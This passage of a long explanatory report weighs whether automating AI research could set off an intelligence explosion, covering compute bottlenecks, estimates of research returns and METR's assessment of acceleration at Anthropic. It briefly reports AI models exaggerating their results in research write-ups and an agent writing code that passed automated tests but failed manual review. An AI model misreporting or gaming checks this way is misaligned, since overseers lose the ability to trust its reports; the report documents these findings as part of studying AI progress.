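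The logic of this objection is right. Earlier machines, like chip-design software, could not learn new tasks, so a century of data on them is little guide to a system that can. But the date of 2030 rests on extending trends in AI benchmarks to physical work, which is a much weaker argument. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario also already breaks sharply with the past.

People who are optimistic about AI's abilities can still doubt the growth forecasts. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years and consider rates above 10 per cent extremely unlikely. All these forecasts cover an economy that includes physical work in kitchens, hospitals and building sites. Research inside an AI company involves almost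 none, so the weak link there is more likely to be equipment than people.

### Computing power for experiments

The main candidate for a bottleneck is computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, and the number of experiments they can run depends on how many chips they have. Adding automated researchers does not increase the supply of chips until someone builds more.

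The same kind of formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose computing power and researchers' labour each make up half the cost of research, the supply of computing power is fixed, and AI multiplies the research workforce.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the workforce | With an unlimited workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
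| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | about 330 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine could at most double the pace. If computing power made up three quarters of the cost, the gain would be at most a third. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousandfold workforce would bring an eightfold gain, so research could accelerate greatly despite a bottleneck. If the supply of chips is fixed, a single company could use its savings on staff to outbid rivals for them, but those savings wouldn't help the industry as a whole.

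Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the mix about the same.

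Two versions of the model give different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. The baseline version, which counts raw computing power, gives about 2.6. At that value, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. The other version counts experiments near the scale of the leading models, by dividing a company's research computing power by the amount needed to train a leading model. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

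Invented numbers show how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that pay stays the same, the price of computing power falls tenfold, and companies respond by giving each researcher 100 times as much of it. Measured by computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2, which is a very strong response to the price. But suppose that the largest training runs also become 100 times as big. Each large experiment then costs ten times as much, because it uses 100 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, and each researcher can run exactly as many as before. Measured by large experiments per researcher, the elasticity is zero. Companies have not cut back despite the higher cost, which suggests that they cannot do without these experiments.

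The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how large a model researchers need to test an idea. If a small model is good enough, raw computing power is the better measure, and researchers could get much further by designing better small experiments. If they need a model close to the largest size, the number of large experiments is the better measure. The size they need probably falls somewhere between these two cases and varies with the kind of research.

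The data cannot settle the matter. Four companies provide very few yearly observations, and they rarely publish how much computing power goes to research. They were also growing very quickly, and may have bought chips because they had investors' money and believed larger models would be better, rather than because chips had become cheap relative to staff. Even a precise estimate would describe a period in which the number of researchers per chip changed modestly. Automation could change that number by a factor of thousands, and nobody knows whether the elasticity would stay the same.

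### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

One reason to take the pessimistic version seriously, given by the research group Epoch AI, is that some of the most valuable innovations in AI only help at large scale. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with the computing power used in training.

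AI research can also face the drug industry's problem of predictive validity. Suppose a new method saves nothing in models small enough to test every day, but halves the cost of training a model 100 times as large and cuts the cost of the largest models by three quarters. A team that runs only small experiments will discard the method, and so will a million automated researchers with the same limit, unless they can work out from theory, or from a trend across several small sizes, that the benefit would grow.

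If the largest past gains in software appeared because companies kept building larger models, then some of the progress that looks like the result of clever research came partly from more hardware. In that case, researchers confined to today's chips would not repeat those gains at the same rate, no matter how many researchers there were.

Some AI research, such as rewriting a program to run faster, avoids this problem. Better researchers could also waste less computing power, for example by stopping hopeless runs early or finding errors before a run begins. But these savings are limited. If half of all experiments were wasted and AI prevented all of that waste, the same chips would support twice as many useful experiments, and a further doubling would have to come from somewhere else.

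### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics in late 2026 is the best example of a field with few such limits. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Nobody had to grow a cell culture or wait for a machine. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

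Benjamin Jones had argued a year earlier that very capable AI could enormously multiply progress in pure mathematics, because nearly all of the work is thinking. The manuscripts support his argument for solving stated problems. Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth stating, and they must read the answers before building on them. Checking still takes some effort too, since OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. But these tasks are all mental, and AI may eventually do them too.

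Laboratory scientists report a different experience. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

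The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Still, Jones's model would predict a growing backlog if ideas had become easy to produce and experiments had not become easy to run. The time savings also point to a modest gain. If a scientist with a 40-hour week can do the same work in 33 hours and spends the other seven on more of it, she gets about 20 per cent more done, or less if she has to wait for a free slot on a microscope.

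AI companies could look for the same sign in their own research. If automated researchers produce ideas faster than the company can test them, the queue for computing power will grow, and adding more researchers will mostly lengthen it. A short queue would be stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than any count of AI-written code.

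## Do research returns fall too fast for the loop to sustain itself?

Even if no single step held back an AI company's research, its feedback loop could fade because discoveries get harder to make. Economists have found this effect in almost all of the many fields where they have looked for it. Rising difficulty does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the loop can keep accelerating if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of research. Nobody has yet measured the ratio between the two well enough to tell whether that would happen in AI.

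### Falling research productivity

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat the growth of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Unlike a headcount, this measure accounts for equipment and for differences in researchers' skill.

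Computer chips are the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". By 2014, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher then contributed about an eighteenth as much growth, a fall of nearly 7 per cent a year. Research productivity for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell by around 5 per cent a year, because yields rose fairly steadily while research on them expanded much faster.

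The results for medicine are more mixed. According to MIT Sloan, the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell by 3.5 per cent a year. That is about half as fast as in Eroom's law, partly because Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for researchers' pay, which has risen faster than inflation. For cancer, they found that the years of life saved per published study have fallen since the 1970s, by a factor of 1.2 for all studies and 4.8 for clinical trials. But cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field's productivity can rise for a time before it falls.

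Across the American economy, research effort has grown by more than 4 per cent a year since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell about 41-fold over that time, halving every 13 years. The β of 3 in the earlier worked examples is close to their economy-wide estimate.

### Doubts about the measurements

The blog Nintil points out that the chip figures depend heavily on which companies' research is counted, and that Intel's spending dominates the result wherever it is included. Perhaps Intel got worse at research and ideas did not get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues used a figure near the middle of their alternatives, but it is also unclear how much research by companies that make chip-making equipment should count.

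Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises another doubt, about whether percentage growth per researcher is the right measure of research output. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as one doubling, and so does going from a billion to two billion, although the second adds a million times as many transistors. If the second doubling takes 18 times as many engineers, each of them adds about 55,000 times as many transistors. Percentage growth is still the natural measure for a feedback loop in AI software, because doubling a system's efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run.

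The magazine Asterisk disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, researchers may be finding as many ideas as ever while firms turn fewer of them into growth. Whole-economy figures can't distinguish this from ideas getting harder to find, because they relate the number of researchers directly to productivity. This objection is weaker for chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured technical performance.

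### The threshold for acceleration

A falling level of research productivity does not by itself settle whether a loop would accelerate. The idea production function gives the condition:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. The amount of research effort, L, then depends only on the quality of the software, A. Chan and colleagues consider two ways better software could increase L. If AI systems need less compute to run, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If they need less compute to train, the same chips can train a more capable system. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises the effective number of researchers in proportion, though they call the assumption "potentially questionable".

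In either case L = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

The A^λ part comes from the growing research workforce and the A^(−β) part from the growing difficulty. The workforce effect is larger if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

Economists can estimate r from a period in which people did all the research. If A grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, as in the first worked example. Rearranging gives

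r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the new software supports more research than it took to produce.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A in the equation for A's absolute rate of change. Both versions of r have a threshold of 1, but their values otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 in the usual definition and 1.2 in Ord's.

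### A loop that speeds up and one that fades

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so it doubles each time efficiency rises 32-fold. If λ is 0.3 instead, r is 0.75 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.1), so it halves each time efficiency rises about 1,000-fold. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months in both.

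| Months | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Pace if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 0.75 | Pace if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 32 | 2 | 12 | 0.78 |
| 35 | about 1,000 | 4 | 32 | 0.71 |
| 41 | about 33,000 | 8 | 52 | 0.67 |

The accelerating loop would reach infinite efficiency after about 46 months if the generation time could shrink to zero. The other loop slows so gradually that its efficiency still rises about 1,000-fold in seven years.

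The table also leaves out the jump in the pace of progress when AI first takes over research. If automation made the research workforce 1,000 times as large overnight, the pace would rise about 63-fold with λ at 0.6 and about 8-fold with λ at 0.3. In the second case the pace would then decline, but efficiency would have to rise about a billion-fold before the pace fell back to its starting level. A loop with r below 1 can therefore still produce an enormous burst of progress, provided that shortages of chips or other inputs don't stop it first.

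### Chips and the whole economy

The formula gives very different values of r for the two best-known cases. Transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year and chip research by about 7 per cent, so r was around 5. Productivity in the American economy has grown by a little over 1 per cent a year since the 1930s and research effort by more than 4 per cent, so r has been around 0.3.

Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips than for the economy, but chips made much more progress as research got harder. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times while research productivity fell 18-fold. The economy's productivity doubled fewer than two times while its research productivity fell 41-fold over a longer period. So falling research productivity is by itself weak evidence about whether a loop could sustain itself.

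Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers implies that the loop needed an r of 80 to sustain itself, because people did nearly all of the work that limited progress. An r of 5 was still far below that. In this model, an r of 5 would have been more than enough if the engineers had been software running on their own chips.

Even that depends on measuring chips by the right quantity. If a chip with twice as many transistors supported only 10 per cent more research, each doubling of transistors would count as about a seventh of a doubling in research, and the relevant r would be about 0.7. The same problem arises in AI, since a system with a better benchmark score may not be better at research to the same degree.

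A low r matters less if research effort grows for reasons outside the loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) estimates that world research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year and argues that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. If AI made total research effort double every year and r were 0.3, technology would eventually grow by more than 20 per cent a year. That growth would last only as long as companies kept supplying more chips or better AI, and only if the extra labour could do the work that limits progress.

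### Estimates for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one of the first attempts to find r for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved. The halving time was 16 months for training image-recognition systems, four to six months for translation systems, and about eight months for language models, with a range of five to 14. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which puts r above 1, and they gave a range of 1 to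 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for three branches of AI, using published research to measure effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares several of the published figures with his own estimate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
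| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about which data to use.

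Ho and Whitfill have strong doubts about that data. Counting papers or authors in one branch of AI leaves out ideas from others. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision research: residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that software improved steadily.

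They then estimated r from OpenAI's own growth. Each year between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. If computing power makes up two thirds of research costs, these figures give an r of about 0.95. This method is also flawed, because it attributes the whole field's progress to growth in one company's resources.

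A bigger problem is that research also depends on computing power, and the loop adds researchers but not chips. If researchers' labour accounts for a third of research and the two inputs combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, doubling labour alone achieves only a third as many doublings of efficiency as doubling both. That would cut even the estimate of 1.89 to 0.63. The estimates above 1 therefore support an intelligence explosion only if automated researchers can make progress without a matching rise in computing power, and Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle whether they can.

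The answer also depends heavily on how researchers measure software progress, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows. Published estimates for language models range from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for small models, to a tenfold gain, when researchers count every kind of software improvement. If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, r is a little under 0.5 on the lowest estimate and about 2.6 on the highest.

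Cunningham and colleagues also examine whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point since companies launched coding agents, with signs that it is rising.

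### How fast would it accelerate?

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a period of steady growth, but not their separate values, and the speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between them. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their tenfold speed-up comes after about 17 months.

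A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most versions of the model assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If both numbers were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. Forecasts of when AI progress will reach some dramatic speed are therefore even less reliable than the claim that it would accelerate.

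### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

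An intelligence explosion in this model requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the company has the same number of automated researchers to do them, so it has to spread the same computing power across more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower of the two.

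For efficiency, r is closer to 1, the threshold for the loop to sustain itself. The computing power that language models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combined this figure with three estimates of training efficiency to get an overall gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4, which makes r just 1.07.

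To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work it could not do before, based on his estimate of how research divides into short and long tasks. After removing the progress that came from larger training runs, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

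In 49 per cent of simulations that varied all the inputs, both values were above 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The figure also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

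### When several fields speed each other up

AI could also help to improve fields other than AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no field could overcome them alone.

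A simplified case with two fields shows how this works. Suppose that software research and chip research each have a return of 0.7 from their own progress, so that either one alone would fade. Suppose also that each gets a return of 0.4 from progress in the other. When the two advance together, each has a total return of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and growth accelerates. If the returns from the other field are b for software and c for chips, the combined value is

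0.7 + √(b × c)

If better software helped chip research but better chips didn't help software research, b would be zero and the combined value would still be 0.7. A second field helps sustain an acceleration only if its progress also speeds up research in the first. For larger networks, the same test uses the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of all these effects, which measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself.

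Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The simulation is useful mainly because it suggests that the loop could sustain itself even if r for software is below 1. Its six-year figure deserves much less confidence, because links between fields are even harder to measure than returns within one field, and infinite growth again means the model has stopped applying. A loop that runs through chips also has to wait for factories. The economic part of the loop is easier to observe, since Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies already use revenue from better models to buy more chips.

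*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that if organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. An estimate based on one company's data could therefore miss a self-amplifying loop across the industry.

### Researchers unlike any human

All these estimates come from a period when research effort grew mostly by adding people and chips. Automated researchers could differ from people in ways that raise or lower r.

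AI systems might be better than any human researcher. Chan and colleagues note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, gains in capability could add far more to research than the model assumes. Ord argues that the standard equations describe an "efficiency explosion", in which AI labour becomes more plentiful but no more intelligent. He suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence when that was more productive. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but nobody knows how much research a given gain in intelligence would add, or how quickly such gains would get harder to find.

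Copies of one AI system could also be less useful than the same number of people, who have different training and hunches. The copies may all try the same approach first, which would lower λ. But they might also share results faster and more completely than people do. The history of human research provides no direct evidence on which effect would be larger.

The workforce would also grow far beyond anything in the data. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the technology limits how much research can usefully happen at once, but it is harder to estimate.

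Finally, r may change as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. Amdahl's law applies here too, because speeding up one half of the training process can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Some gains also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so an r above 1 today would show that acceleration could start, but not how far it would go.

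### Measuring returns directly

Better records would narrow the estimates. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they use to train their models, so that others can calculate this rate. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

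Researchers cannot use records of past research to separate the effects of causes that changed together, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. Another would test whether methods that work in small models still work in larger ones. A third would change the training data and the algorithms separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data, which automated researchers might not be able to produce as easily as better algorithms. Only a few companies can afford to test a method at the scale of the largest models, which limits these experiments.

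AI companies could also measure λ for automated researchers before they automate research completely. They could give 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI system the same research problem and the same total computing power for experiments, then compare the results. If 1,000 copies got little further than 10, a workforce of 20 million would speed up research much less than its size suggests.

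## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

AI companies already hand much of their research to AI, so some of the effect should be visible before anyone fully automates the work. The companies publish a lot about how much AI does for them, but much less about how fast their models improve as a result. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* concludes that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that it is less clear how much automation will accelerate AI capabilities. A large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in the pace of model improvement, because coding is only part of research and research is only one cause of progress.

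### Code and delegated work

Anthropic has published the most figures. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026. It also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code was in the low single digits at the start of 2025.

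Neither figure measures how much more the engineers achieve. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 per cent of their code would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the true gain from Anthropic's code output, and the discussion of his estimate shows how much the gain depends on the work that surrounds coding. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and checking, then their output could only double even if AI wrote the code instantly. With planning and checking still fixed, output could rise 45-fold only if coding had taken up about 98 per cent of their time.

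Engineers are almost certainly doing less planning and checking for each line of code. They may be writing code that matters less, or building five versions of something instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Building five versions is a real gain, but much less than a fivefold one if four of them are thrown away. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code had become the new bottleneck, much as verification did in chip design.

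Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure more than coding. The company used AI models to rate who led each piece of research and development work, and estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of it in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work at a high level. The rise is large, but the raters were Anthropic's own models, and we can infer little from Claude's share about how much of the work was difficult or was holding back progress.

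OpenAI instead compares workdays, and its agents put in 3.1 for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this figure as the amount of work the company hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. A researcher who sets three agents to work on ideas she would otherwise have skipped triples the work under way, but may not get three times as many useful results.

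### Are developers and researchers more productive?

The best-known controlled study found that AI made developers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a follow-up that suggests one reason. An AI agent working alone on a few of the same tasks often wrote code that passed every automated test, but the code very rarely passed a manual review.

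METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first study now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed many of the tasks where AI helped most from the comparison. This reluctance makes such trials harder to run as the tools improve.

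Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's impressions, and in the first trial those impressions were wrong even about whether AI helped. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.

Anthropic's employees have estimated that Mythos, a model that appeared in April 2026, made them about four times as productive. People who accept this estimate still disagree about how much it would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too pessimistic, and guesses that progress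 would double if the staff worked about five times as fast. It estimates that, in the AI Futures Project's model, they would need to work about eight times as fast. So a fourfold gain could mean that progress had almost doubled or had barely changed, depending on how much research is limited by computing power for experiments.

### Can AI do the research itself?

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether AI can replace a researcher rather than just help one. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results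 are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

In the test on two unpublished papers described earlier (Kirgis et al., 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*), the agents did all the engineering without help, but the quality of their research fell short.

This agrees with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Its judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web. But choosing a good next step in a project someone else designed is easier than choosing the project.

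AI systems have also beaten human experts outright on an AI safety research problem, as Chan and colleagues point out, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Results this uneven are hard to turn into a single number, and they go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the skills that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues covered three research problems in total, so they show that AI could not replace a research team in mid-2026, but not how much it was already contributing to one.

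### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

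The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The answer depends on the choices it made:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

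Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

Adding recent unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He points out that the data from public models alone can be explained by one jump, when Mythos appeared, and no other change of pace.

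METR based its conclusion on more than this index, but outsiders can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they usually would with a scientific paper.

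There are two reasons to give that judgement some weight. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have been exaggerating. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

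### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

A company can improve its models faster because AI helps its researchers, but also because it buys more chips, hires more people or adopts a better training method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change.

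Training compute is only part of what a company uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80 per cent leaves out the computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

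If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, progress would be only 1.46 times as fast, so AI by itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic.

METR could answer that AI still caused the whole gain, because Anthropic would not have bought the extra chips without AI's help. That may be true, but the difference between gains from AI labour and gains from extra chips matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Anthropic could add chips quickly in 2026 because its revenue was growing quickly. If progress became ten times faster, the supply of chips could not keep up, and the pace would then depend on what AI labour can do without extra chips.

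The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for Anthropic's recent speedup that doesn't involve AI accelerating research. The industry's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

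This is the best alternative explanation, partly because it uses only public data and explains why the industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice. It also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. But the data are sparse, as nostalgebraist concedes, and METR saw evidence about Anthropic's training that nostalgebraist did not. A third possibility is that a new and larger model produced a one-time jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well.

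### Google DeepMind and the industry as a whole

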